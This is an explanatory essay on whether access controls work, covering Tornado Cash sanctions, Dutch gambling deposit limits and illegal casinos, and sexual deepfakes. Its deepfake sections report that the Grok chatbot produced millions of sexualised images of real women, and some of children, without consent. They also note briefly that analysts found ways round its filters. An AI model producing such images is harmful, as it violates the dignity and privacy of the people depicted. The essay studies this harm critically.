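At first most big block builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions. In August 2023 a federal court ruled that the Treasury was entitled to sanction the mixer, and by the end of that month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including its transactions. Many seem to have been waiting to find out whether the law applied to them.

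Proposers hardly changed their behavior. The two largest, which together proposed 40% of blocks, accepted Tornado Cash transactions throughout, while some smaller ones never did. These smaller proposers couldn't see what was in the blocks, but they knew who had built them and could accept blocks only from builders that excluded Tornado Cash transactions.

Builders' refusals made little difference to users, because a transaction needs only one willing builder. After August 2023 nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions handled by large builders went through a single company, Titan Builder, which made about a tenth of all blocks. A user rejected by other builders only had to wait for a willing one, and research cited by Brownworth and colleagues put the delays in seconds. A control on builders therefore achieves almost nothing until practically all of them join in, whereas a control on users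 reduces harm a bit for each person it deters, so that if 72% of users stop, use falls by 72%.

Brownworth and colleagues still call the mixer's position precarious because Titan could have changed its mind. Titan apparently didn't, since Liu and colleagues found that it built about a third of the blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions over the whole sanctions period.

Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions earned builders and proposers lower fees on average, so money doesn't explain why some kept including them. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the reasons were philosophical. Some people in crypto do believe strongly that nobody should censor a blockchain, but accepting every transaction is also less work than running a filter.

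Even the strictest block builders filtered only transactions made directly with the pools. One of them, rsync-builder, made 10.8% of all blocks and kept the mixer's own transactions out of every one. It made the same share, 10.8%, of the blocks that included payments from people whose entire balance came from Tornado Cash. Users could get past its filter with a single extra step, as they could with the website screen of April 2022.

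### The courts

The Treasury won in court in August 2023, but the appeals court ruled in November 2024 that sanctions law didn't cover the immutable pools. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list four months later.

The criminal cases against the developers rest on other laws. In 2023 prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions, and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The first two charges each carry up to 20 years in prison, and the third carries up to five. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on the third charge and could not agree on the other two. In June 2026 TRM Labs described the proceedings as still under way.

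The appeals ruling protects a program that nobody controls, but not the people who run a service around it. Using the pools no longer breaks US sanctions, but anyone who wants to build a convenient new website for them has to consider Storm's conviction. That may be one reason the money seems to have come back faster than the users.

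## Where gamblers go when licensed sites tighten their rules

Blockchain records show every payment but not who made it, so researchers could only guess which kinds of people had left Tornado Cash. Gambling regulators know much more about players, at least while they use licensed sites. Deposit limits are meant for people who lose more than they can afford. But the limits could mainly protect people who don't need them, because those who do may also be the most willing to look for a casino without limits.

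### What changed at licensed sites

The Dutch rules of October 2024 require a monthly check at €700 of net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals). They also require players to contact the operator before setting a deposit limit above €350 a month. For players under 24, the thresholds are €300 for the check and €150 for the deposit limit.

Heavy losses at licensed sites fell almost immediately. The Dutch regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit (Ksa), found that the average monthly loss per account fell from €116 in the eight months before the rules to €81 in the eight months after. The share of accounts losing more than €1,000 a month fell from 3.9% to 0.9%, and those accounts' share of the operators' revenue fell from 74% to 21%.

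Enforcement seems to have helped. The share of accounts over the net deposit threshold fell from 9.7% to 3.8% in October 2024. It reached 2.2% in March 2025, after Ksa confronted operators about how they carried out the checks. By the second half of 2025, 0.6% of accounts were losing over €1,000 a month, according to Ksa's half-yearly market review, *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026* (2026).

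Licensed online revenue in 2025 was about €1.2 billion, 17% less than in 2024. H2 Gambling Capital, a commercial data company, estimated that the EU's licensed online market grew by 11% over the same period. The rules are very probably the main cause of the fall. Revenue fell sharply in October 2024, three months before the gambling tax went up, and the share of accounts with small losses hardly changed.

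### One gambler with several accounts

These figures are for accounts, and one person can have several. Each operator checks only its own customers' deposits, so someone who used to lose €1,500 a month at one casino can lose €500 at each of three without triggering a check. The number of accounts losing over €1,000 then falls by one, although the gambler loses as much as before. Someone with accounts at all 27 licensed operators active in December 2025 could deposit €18,900 a month without being checked.

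Ksa's early measurements didn't show players spreading their gambling across more sites, as the number of accounts per player stayed at about 2.5. Over a longer period, however, the average number of licensed operators each player visited rose from 2.8 in the second half of 2024 to 3.0 in the first half of 2025 and 3.2 in the second half. Tupikova (2026) reported in *Ksa Market Report Shows Dutch Licensed Gambling Shrank in 2025* that the number of accounts rose again in early 2026 while the number of players held steady. Still, 60% of players visited only one operator in late 2025, and 21% visited four or more.

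Losses per player are therefore a better guide than losses per account. They fell from €160 a month in the first half of 2024 to €117 a year later, then rose to €124 in the second half of 2025. That is still 22% below the level before the rules, whereas the average loss per account fell by 37%, to €73. Extra accounts probably explain a good part of the fall in losses per account, but not all of it. The rise to €124 may not be real, because Ksa estimates the number of players from a panel of only about 300 gamblers.

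Dutch gamblers can currently avoid a check by opening an account at another licensed casino, which still has to watch for signs of addiction. Policymakers are considering a single deposit limit across all licensed operators to stop this. But Michel Groothuizen, who chairs the regulator Ksa, acknowledged that the limit could push some players to illegal sites, according to SBC News' *Dutch regulator warns black market nearing half of gambling spend*.

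Smaller losses don't necessarily mean less addiction, either. The research company Ipsos surveyed 7,608 Dutch people in spring 2025, about half a year after the rules took effect. It asked gamblers nine questions about their habits, such as whether they had bet more than they could afford, and classed 9% of online gamblers as high-risk, the same as a year earlier. The moderate-risk group grew from 9% to 11%. Half a year may be too short for a gambling problem to improve, but these results are a reason not to assume that harm fell as much as losses did.

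### Most of the players, about half of the money

Ksa counts the users of illegal sites with a panel run by the research company GfK. About 6,000 people have let GfK's software record which websites they visit on their phones and computers. In the first quarter of 2025, 93% of the online gamblers in the panel used only licensed sites in a typical month. By the second half of the year that share had fallen to 91%, while Ksa estimated that licensed sites got only 53% of the money.

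Both figures can be right if people on illegal sites lose far more than people on licensed ones. In the second half of 2025, licensed sites took about €100 million a month from about 500,000 players, an average of €200 each. If that was 53% of the total, illegal sites took about €89 million a month. Judging by the panel, about 50,000 people used illegal sites, so they would have lost an average of nearly €1,800 a month each, about nine times the figure for licensed sites.

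The true gap may be smaller. People who gamble heavily and in secret are probably less willing than most to install monitoring software, so the panel may miss some of those who lose the most. If 100,000 people used illegal sites instead of 50,000, the average loss there would be about €900 a month, still more than four times the loss at licensed sites.

SBC News' *KSA views ‘structural shift’ as Dutch online gambling revenue falls sharply* reported that VNLOK, the trade association for licensed operators, calls the share of players a "false metric". VNLOK's members would gain from looser rules, but it has a point. The rules exist mainly for people with heavy losses, who count for much more in the share of money than in the share of players.

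The panel offers only weak evidence about who moved. The number of people gambling only on illegal sites rose from about 19,000 a month in the first half of 2025 to 30,000 in the second half, and the number using both kinds of site rose from 15,000 to 20,000. The panel has 300 gamblers, so 30,000 people correspond to perhaps 10 or 20 members, and a few of them changing their habits could produce the whole rise. If the trend is real, it is worrying because a licensed operator can't intervene with someone who has left licensed sites altogether.

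Ksa's own estimates don't support the statement in its 2025 publications that most people who visit illegal sites also gamble at licensed ones. Even in the first half of 2025, slightly more people used only illegal sites than used both.

### Why the estimate went from 49% to 56% to 53%

Illegal casinos don't publish accounts, so Ksa estimates their revenue from how often people in the Netherlands google their names. The idea came from Nederlandse Loterij, a partly state-owned lottery company that also has an online gambling licence. It had noticed that many customers reached its betting site, Toto, by googling the name.

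Ksa's *Zoekvolumemethode om omvang illegale markt te schatten* explains how the regulator turns searches into money. It compared searches for licensed brands with the revenue those brands reported, and found that brands with more searches generally earned more. For a licensed brand it uses this formula:

Monthly revenue in euros = 78 × (monthly searches)^0.94

The calculation uses 78 for a licensed brand and 218 for an illegal one. A brand with 100,000 searches a month would therefore earn about €3.9 million if licensed and €10.9 million if illegal.

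The figure of 218, which implies that illegal brands earn 2.8 times as much per search as licensed ones, is based on a few illegal brands whose revenue Ksa knew. Nederlandse Loterij had suggested multiplying by two or three, based on Ernst & Young research that included interviews with gambling suppliers, so support for Ksa's figure that looks independent comes partly from the industry. Multiplying by 2 instead of 2.8 would raise the estimated licensed share of money in late 2025 from 53% to about 61%, and multiplying by 3 would lower it to about 51%.

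Searches are also an indirect measure of gambling. Only about 30% of visits to a site start with a Google search, according to Ksa's *Toelichting op de omzetschatting van illegale online-kansspelaanbieders op grond van de zoekvolumemethode*. The method counts searches for the 100 most popular illegal brands and leaves out general searches such as "casino without Cruks" (Cruks is the Dutch register of people who have excluded themselves from gambling). The rules also changed how much licensed sites earned per search. That amount was 25% lower after October 2024, so Ksa left the later months out of its calculations and said it would need a new formula.

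Ksa's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Najaar 2025* (2025) estimated that licensed sites received 49% of the money in the first half of 2025, or €600 million, while illegal sites received €617 million. Six months later the regulator raised its estimate of the licensed share for the same period to 56%. It had found that three illegal operators caused large swings in the search data, and it suspected them of generating fake searches. Ksa removed the three because including them made the illegal market appear to quadruple within a few months and then halve, which it thought unrealistic.

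The 56% figure therefore replaced the 49% figure and does not reflect a rise in the licensed share. The share then fell to 53% in the second half of the year. The revised shares imply that illegal sites took about €470 million in the first half of 2025 and €530 million in the second. These amounts may now be slightly too low, since the three operators presumably have some real customers.

H2 Gambling Capital used to estimate a much higher licensed share. In July 2024 it forecast 87% for that year, then cut this to 77% in November. Ksa had quoted H2's figures for years because it had nothing better, while warning that they were too optimistic. Illegal sites probably take a large share of the money, but 47% may not be the exact figure.

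### How much of the money moved because of the rules

Searches for the top 100 illegal sites averaged 765,000 a month before October 2024 and 941,000 afterwards, a rise of 23%. Ksa published that figure before it removed the three suspicious operators, so some of the rise may be fake.

Even so, it allows a rough calculation. Under Ksa's formula, 23% more searches means about 21% more revenue. The regulator originally estimated that illegal sites earned about €102 million a month in the last quarter of 2024, so they would have gained about €18 million a month. Licensed sites were earning about €25 million a month less than in the first half of 2024. On these figures, illegal sites gained about 70% of what licensed sites lost.

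Gamblers' total losses would still have been about €7 million a month lower. The rules would then have increased harm only if each euro lost at an illegal site did at least 1.4 times as much harm as a euro lost at a licensed one. That is quite possible, since an illegal casino has no duty to step in when a customer is losing control.

However, 70% is probably too high, because it treats all the growth of illegal sites as an effect of the rules. Ksa estimates that the illegal market had been growing since the second half of 2023, more than a year before the rules. That growth started around the time the Netherlands banned untargeted gambling advertising, which made licensed brands less visible, though the timing may be a coincidence. The 70% figure could also be too low if the people who moved were unusually heavy gamblers, because revenue may then have grown faster than searches.

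Tax increases also make it harder to tell why players leave licensed sites. The gambling tax rose in January 2025 and again a year later, to 37.8%. A licensed casino can recover some of the cost by paying out less in prizes, which gives players a reason to go elsewhere. *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026), a joint study by the finance ministry and the regulator, the Ksa, concluded that the effect of the tax couldn't be separated from that of the other changes, but found that the licensed share was falling before the first tax rise. This suggests that the tax didn't start the decline, but it doesn't rule out the deposit rules, which took effect three months before that rise.

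Groothuizen thinks the deposit limits may have contributed to the growth of illegal sites. He also blames AI and gambling with cryptocurrency, and points out that illegal markets are growing in other countries. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) said that policy was less effective because of an incomplete understanding of how players, licensed sites, illegal sites and policy affect one another. A comparison with a similar country that kept its rules unchanged would help, but Ksa hasn't made one.

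Players can also move from illegal sites to licensed ones. The Dutch regulator, Ksa, estimates that illegal revenue fell from about €110 million a month to €55 million when the Netherlands first licensed online casinos in October 2021, although it thinks the first figure is too high. Many people switched to the new licensed sites even though these had more safeguards than the illegal ones. Safeguards don't seem to deter most gamblers, at least when the licensed site is easy to find and has the games they want.

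### People who have excluded themselves

Cruks, the Dutch self-exclusion register, lets people ban themselves from licensed gambling websites, casinos and slot machine arcades for at least six months. Licensed websites must check it at every login. People on the register have recognised that they have a gambling problem or are at risk of one, but those determined to gamble can still open an account at an illegal site within minutes.

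Cruks, the Dutch gambling exclusion register, had 111,534 people on it at the end of January 2026. Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), in which a Dutch minister answers questions from the Senate, says that people who signed up voluntarily asked for an average of 32 years. Those who left in 2025 had stayed for an average of 210 days, about a month more than the six-month minimum. Some of them signed up again at once to lock themselves out for another six months. Cruks deletes people's data when they leave, so nobody can tell how many did this.

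Britain has a similar register, GAMSTOP, which covers all gambling websites with a British licence. The September 2025 part of the Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* (2025) describes two discussion groups that the regulator commissioned, in which four women and three men talked about using unlicensed sites while they were on the register. People who had themselves been harmed by gambling led the groups.

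This confirms that some excluded people use illegal sites, but it can't show how many do, because the researchers chose these seven for having used such sites and found them through support groups for gamblers. For ethical reasons, they included only people whose experience with the sites was at least a year old, so participants may have misremembered it.

The researchers also surveyed 1,007 online gamblers and asked about GAMSTOP. Because many gamblers can't tell whether a site has a licence, they asked about signs of an illegal site, such as paying by credit card, which licensed British sites have had to refuse since 2020. Some other signs, such as trouble withdrawing winnings, can also occur at licensed sites. A survey like this can help find people to interview, but it's a poor way to count excluded gamblers on illegal sites.

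The Dutch figures at least give a rough upper limit on the share of people on the Cruks register who gamble on illegal sites in a given month. In the second half of 2025, more than 100,000 people were on the register, and about 30,000 people a month gambled only on illegal sites, according to an estimate based on the GfK panel. Even if all 30,000 were on the register, they would be less than 30% of the people on it. The real share could be much lower, since people use illegal sites for other reasons too, or somewhat higher if the panel misses heavy gamblers. But most people on the register probably don't use illegal sites in a typical month, even though they could.

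This is encouraging, but deposit limits are different. Most people on the register chose to be there, so a small obstacle may be enough to help them keep to their decision to stop, whereas a gambler who reaches a deposit limit during a losing streak hasn't made that decision.

### Blocking websites and payments

A government can also make illegal sites harder to reach. It usually tells internet providers to stop translating the site's name into the numerical address of its server. This is inexpensive, but users can switch to another translation service, and the site's operator can register a new name. Blocking the numerical address itself is harder to get around, but it may cut off legal websites that share the server.

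By 2018, most EU countries were blocking gambling sites and about 30% were blocking payments, but there was hardly any research on whether this worked. A 2023 literature review found only 14 publications on the subject, and many described a country's policy or analysed its laws. None measured the effect of blocking payments.

Two of the 14 studies tested whether internet providers were blocking the sites they were supposed to. In Greece, providers blocked from 22% to 100% of the addresses on the official list. The list also contained duplicates, expired addresses and three sites unrelated to gambling. In Cyprus, the list grew from 95 entries in 2013 to 2,563 in 2017, which suggests that keeping such a list up to date takes a lot of work. The tests checked whether blocks were in place, but not whether they reduced gambling.

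Better figures for Britain have since appeared in the October 2025 part of the Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* (2025). When the commission finds an illegal site, it warns the operator to block British visitors within 48 hours. It also asks the companies that host the site and register its name to suspend it, and asks Google and Bing to remove it from their search results. Between April and June 2025 it sent operators 145 warnings, and operators blocked British visitors from 108 sites. That is a surprisingly high number for companies that were already breaking British law. Many of them hold licences in other countries, which they may not want to risk.

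The commission then compared estimated traffic to about 160 sites in the month before it acted with the average for the next three months. Traffic fell by 32% on average:

| Action | Average fall in traffic | Number of sites |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar blocked the site's name | 91% | 8 |
| Operator blocked British visitors | 60% | 53 |
| Bing removed the site | 52% | 28 |
| Google removed the site | 30% | 80 |
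| Facebook removed the site | 8% | 57 |

The commission often took several actions against the same site, so the figures don't isolate the effect of each one. This probably explains why removal from Bing appears to work better than removal from Google, which far more people use. The 91% figure also comes from only eight sites.

More importantly, these figures measure how much traffic a site lost, not how much less people gambled. Somebody who moves to a different illegal casino, or follows the same casino to a new address, counts as a success, and the commission has seen operators begin to rotate their addresses. A British gambler with a VPN may also look like a foreign visitor. The figures are good evidence that blocking hurts the individual site, which loses customers and has to spend money to win them back, but it is still unknown whether blocking reduces illegal gambling as a whole.

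Ksa noticed in its search data that when a gambling brand closes, searches for it very quickly drop to almost nothing. Gamblers don't seem very loyal to a brand they can no longer reach, but they may start searching for another one instead.

Payments may be a better target, because a casino can replace a web address in minutes but can't operate without a way to take deposits. Norway has ordered its banks to block payments to foreign gambling sites. The regulator in charge considers this effective, but that is its opinion rather than a measured result. Gamblers can get around such a block by using foreign payment services and digital wallets. In Australia, the communications regulator can ask internet providers to block gambling sites that lack authorisation, but the 2023 review found no good measurement of how much this reduced gambling there.

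Other countries are becoming interested in payments. The British commission has started reporting illegal casinos' transactions to Visa, but says this work is at an early stage. Mertens (2026) reports in *Ksa en OM onderzochten strafrechtelijke mogelijkheden tegen PSP's* that the Dutch regulator and public prosecutors looked into holding banks to account for their part in the finances of illegal sites. In *KSA Chairman* (Tupikova, 2026), Groothuizen calls it "naïve" to think that a national regulator can beat an illegal market that crosses borders. Ksa and the British commission have begun to act jointly against sites that target both countries.

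### Polymarket's location block

In January 2022 Polymarket, a website where people bet on events such as elections, agreed to pay $1.4 million to settle a case with the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which said the site had offered contracts without the required licence. Polymarket then blocked visitors with American internet addresses. But the smart contracts that held the bets and paid out the winnings stayed on a public blockchain, where anyone could use them.

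Americans could get around Polymarket's block in two ways. The easier was to use the website through a VPN, which generally worked because the site didn't ask ordinary traders for identification. The harder was to use the smart contracts directly. But a bet needs somebody on the other side, and Polymarket came to match buyers with sellers on its own servers, which were less open than the contracts. Someone who bypassed the company completely could still hold or transfer a bet, but would have struggled to find a good price for it.

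The block didn't stop the site from growing. People traded more than $3 billion there on the 2024 presidential election, while Americans were officially barred. Every trade is public, but a blockchain address doesn't reveal its owner's nationality, so the records can't show how much of that money was American or how many Americans gave up when the site refused them. If large bettors were more willing than small ones to use a VPN, the block could have kept out most American users but still let in much of the American money. The Dutch market has a similar split, with most gamblers staying on licensed sites but much of the money going to unlicensed ones.

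In November 2024, the FBI searched the home of Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, reportedly to find out whether the site was still accepting American customers despite its block. The investigation ended in July 2025 without charges. Polymarket then bought a licensed exchange, and late that year it began to let Americans back in through a separate app. Americans who had been using a VPN now had a legal alternative, but the app checks their identity.

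## What sexual deepfakes show about ease of access

In crypto and gambling, researchers mostly saw what happened when somebody closed or narrowed a convenient route. With sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people, they could also see what happened when somebody opened one. In late 2025 a large social network made it very easy to create these images, which skilled people had been able to do at home for three years. If freely available tools make interface controls pointless, this should have made little difference, because anyone who wanted such images could already make them.

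### What people could already do

Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that makes realistic pictures from a written description, came out in August 2022. By itself it was not very good at depicting a particular person. Users got around this with adapters, small files that adjust the model and are trained on photographs of one person. An adapter can be harmless, such as one used to mock a president, but many of them were not harmless.

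*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examines Civitai, a website where people share image models and adapters. The first file tagged "celebrity" appeared there in November 2022, the month the site launched. By December 2024 there were 34,439 such files, with almost 15 million downloads. Of about 2,000 models of real people studied more closely, 96% depicted women. Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its own pages, but it couldn't see what people made at home with downloaded files.

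Using these files took a decent graphics card, some software and patience. People without those could pay for a "nudify" app. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how a customer uploads an ordinary photo, perhaps from a school yearbook, and gets a fake nude within minutes. The company behind the app handles the model, so the customer needs no skill. An early app, from 2019, had more than 95,000 active users. Many current apps presumably run on open-weight models, since no developer can cut them off for misuse.

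### Nine days on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Grok has a public account on X, so a user could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly underneath. The Independent reported that on 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature for altering real photos. Two days later Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made.

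Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. At least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson's (2026) analysis for the New York Times, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

Some people were already using Grok this way. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 20,000 Grok images between 25 December and 1 January, mostly before the surge. It reported in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and that four-fifths of those people were women. Simple requests had worked, so users hadn't needed tricks to get past a safeguard. The main change at the new year was the number of people asking.

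### How the estimates work

Conger and colleagues got the total number of images, 4.4 million, from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images that Grok posted in the first week of January. One model detected women and the other classified images as sexual or not. The journalists checked a selection by hand and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts were sexualised images of women. Applied to the total, that share gives 1.8 million images.

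The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over about eleven days. It counted an image as sexual if the person was in a sexual position, wore revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or had fluid on them that was meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* put the count at 12,995, or 65% of the sample. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, that is about 3 million.

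The second estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days. Its sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Because that count is small, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone.

Both estimates rely on software to judge which images are sexual, and neither could check whether the person pictured had consented. They therefore also count images made by people who put themselves in a bikini as a joke, as Musk did. But so many women complained publicly that such images can't be the main explanation for the high numbers.

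### What the January limits changed

X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 January. About a week later, it said nobody could use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January.

The number of images of people in minimal clothing probably fell even more than their share of all images. Paying users made only 22% of all images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. If they kept making as many images as before, the total fell by 78%. Since the share showing people in minimal clothing dropped from 53% to 10%, the number of those images would have fallen by about 96%. This estimate is rough because some people may have subscribed to continue making images, and paying users may have had different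 tastes from the start.

The limits also cannot be credited with the whole fall. According to Firstpost's *Report reveals Grok AI created 3 million sexualised images* (2026), use seems to have peaked around 2 January, about a week before the first limit, and social media crazes often fade on their own. Most of the measured fall came before X announced its second set of limits, so it is hard to tell how much of it was due to the payment rule and how much to filters that X had quietly added.

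The limits had obvious gaps. After the second set, Grok's account on X mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis, but it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. More seriously, the limits didn't cover Grok's own website and app, which made far more explicit pictures than the account on X had. *Grok'd*, an analysis by CIR, a research group that investigates online abuse, noted in January that the website didn't require a login.

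Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that AI Forensics looked at 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. This shows that people used the other route, but not how many of them had come from X, so displacement could have been small or large. The harm per image could also have been higher or lower than on X, because these pictures were more explicit but didn't automatically appear under the woman's own post.

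The OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters journalists could still get non-consensual sexualised images from Grok around the start of February. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that months later WIRED found sexualised images of famous women among Grok's public creations, and that xAI removed the ones it had identified.

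### How much of the surge came from ease of use?

Publicity is an obvious alternative explanation. The new feature and Musk's post came two days apart, and worldwide news coverage followed, so we can't tell from the figures whether people came because the feature was easy to use or because of the publicity. Still, the same publicity would probably have drawn far fewer people to a program that takes an evening to install.

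The images were also public. In the AI Forensics sample, 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to somebody else's post. Some users probably wanted to humiliate a woman in front of her followers, and a model on a home computer doesn't provide an audience. X had made it easier both to create the images and to spread them. The surge is therefore weaker evidence about a chatbot that shows its images only to the person who asked.

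Nobody has counted the people in the 1.8 million Grok images. They would show 900,000 women if each appeared in two images, but 18,000 if each appeared in 100. Conger and colleagues compared Grok with MrDeepFakes, a large website for sexual deepfakes, which at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 each. The comparison makes Grok look enormous, but a bikini picture is very different from an explicit video.

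Finally, some users might have made similar images with another tool if Grok had refused. But for Grok to have added nothing, people would have had to make nearly all of those images elsewhere, at about 200,000 a day. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gives an idea of what open tools were producing. The study covers everything posted over 41 days in early 2026 on a section of the anonymous forum 4chan where people request and share these images. It found 24,105 sexual deepfakes, about 590 a day, and most of the traceable ones came from open-weight models.

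This was only one forum, and pictures that people keep to themselves aren't counted anywhere. Cui and colleagues also counted only explicit material, while the Grok estimate includes swimwear. But even if only one in 20 of the Grok images met their stricter definition, that would still be 10,000 a day, or 17 times as many as on the forum. The easy interface very likely added a lot of harm, although the 14-fold rise doesn't measure how much.

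In a related argument, CIR says that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana image tool, which filter sexual requests, have been "far less visibly abused at scale". This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because their pictures go only to the user, which makes abuse harder to see. Ding and colleagues cite reporting that people have also used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to put women in bikinis.

CIR's data offer better support for filters. It collected roughly 1,600 requests to Grok in one hour on 7 January, and more than half used similar or repeated wording. A filter that recognised a few dozen phrases could have stopped many of them. The filter would have needed regular updates, since CIR's analysts found two workarounds in 15 minutes, but most users weren't trying to hide what they wanted.

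### The closure of MrDeepFakes

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025), the best study on the sceptics' side, looks at a different kind of user. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires websites to remove them on request. About a week later the deepfake pornography site MrDeepFakes shut down, saying that a company it relied on had permanently withdrawn its service. The study examined whether this reduced or increased activity on other sites.

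They followed three sites for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. One was 4chan. They didn't name the other two, to avoid sending people there. All three host many kinds of sexual material and keep deepfakes, or requests for them, in separate sections.

To avoid the weakness of a simple before-and-after comparison, the researchers used a method called synthetic control, which works as follows:

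1. Take the number of weekly posts in the deepfake section before the law and the closure.
2. Find a weighted mix of other sections on the same site that rose and fell in the same way over that time. It might be 60% of one section and 40% of another.
3. Use the same mix to forecast what the deepfake section would have done afterwards if nothing had happened.
4. Compare the forecast with the actual number. If the mix predicts 1,000 posts a week and 1,700 appear, the estimated effect is 700 posts a week.
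5. Repeat the exercise for each of the other sections, as though it had been the one affected. If the deepfake section departs from its forecast more than all the others do from theirs, chance is a less likely explanation.

| Site and section | Average weekly posts compared with the forecast | Departure larger than in all other sections? |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | 737 more | Yes |
| Site B, AI-generated | 103 more | Yes |
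| Site B, fakes | 17 more | No |
| Site B, celebrities | 65 fewer | No |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more | Yes |

Site A also gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than forecast, and the AI section of Site B gained 11 more. Only one section fell below its forecast, by an amount that could easily be chance. The 4chan result is less certain than it looks, because the researchers had only ten sections to compare there, and one of them would rank first even by chance. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86% asked for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends and classmates.

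Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity elsewhere instead of suppressing it. There is good evidence that they didn't suppress it, but I would be more careful about saying they moved it, since the new activity was too large to have come only from people who had left MrDeepFakes. That site had about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week, whereas Site A alone ended up 737 a week above its forecast.

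AI image tools were improving quickly at the time, which would have made deepfake sections grow faster than sections for ordinary photographs anyway. A forecast based on ordinary photographs can't account for this difference. The rise on Site A also began in March, before the House vote. The researchers suggest that users may have been anticipating the law or reacting to a British online safety deadline that month. 4chan was offline for eleven days in April, which makes its figures harder to interpret.

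The study also counts only people who post, so it wouldn't show whether some of MrDeepFakes' viewers stopped looking for such videos when the site disappeared. But losing their best-known website wasn't much of an obstacle for the people who make and request deepfakes. Something similar had happened in 2018, when Reddit banned its main deepfake community and MrDeepFakes started a week later.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

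In May 2025 Civitai banned all models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws, and predicted that the ban would make sexual deepfakes harder to produce "at least temporarily".

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 33,804 model adapters of real people on Civitai in January 2025. Users were adding almost 2,400 a month by then, and the site eventually deleted at least 50,000.

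Volunteers had begun saving copies before the files disappeared. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July 2025 that more than 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face. That was about 10% of them, and the volunteers were still uploading more. They had probably started with the most popular files, so these may have accounted for a much larger share of use.

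Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed only some of the models that journalists had found and reported to it, and didn't ban the people who had uploaded the most. By early 2026, most of the sexual models shared on the forum studied by Cui and colleagues came from a single archive. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once, but people could still download them.

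The ban may also have pushed people towards 4chan. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports a brief rise in 4chan posts about models, adapters and similar resources in July and August 2025. But its data began on 9 June, after the ban, so they don't show how common such posts were before it.

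The ban therefore made the files harder to find but didn't remove them from the internet. On Civitai, a visitor could search for an actress by name and see sample pictures. On Hugging Face, the copies had meaningless names, so a search for the actress wouldn't find them, and a visitor had to know about the archive. The ban also ended the tips and public rankings that had rewarded people for making new adapters of celebrities. These changes probably put off some casual users, though nobody seems to have measured downloads before and after the ban.

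It did much less for women who aren't famous. Newer tools can work from a single photo, without a special adapter for each person. Cui and colleagues found that 56% of the deepfakes on the forum depicted people who weren't celebrities, whereas earlier research on other sites had found hardly any.

### Casual users and committed ones

These results are compatible because users differ. Most of the people who asked Grok to undress someone were probably already on X, saw others doing it, and typed a sentence. People who post on a deepfake forum had to seek it out. The first group may well give up when a request fails, and defenders of interface controls rely on that friction, but the second group knows where to find other tools.

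Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot to make sexual deepfakes, and another 200 make them with open tools and post them on a forum. If the chatbot's developer adds a filter, and 950 of its users stop making deepfakes while the other 50 join the forum, the number of people making them falls from 1,200 to 250. But the forum grows by 25%, and a researcher who studies only the forum could easily conclude that the filter backfired.

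Closing MrDeepFakes was more like closing one of several forums. Its contributors were already committed, so few of them were casual users who could be deterred.

Medeiros and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that people may not use a free tool even when they have access to it. They analysed 282,154 posts on 4chan from June to November 2025, in threads where people share open tools and instructions. Even there, users made 17,702 requests for somebody else to create an image, and only 62 got a reply that delivered one. The researchers may have missed some answers because they counted only direct replies and relied on software to label the posts. Still, thousands of people were evidently asking for images in a place that offered the means to make them, and most didn't get one, whereas Grok would have answered within moments.

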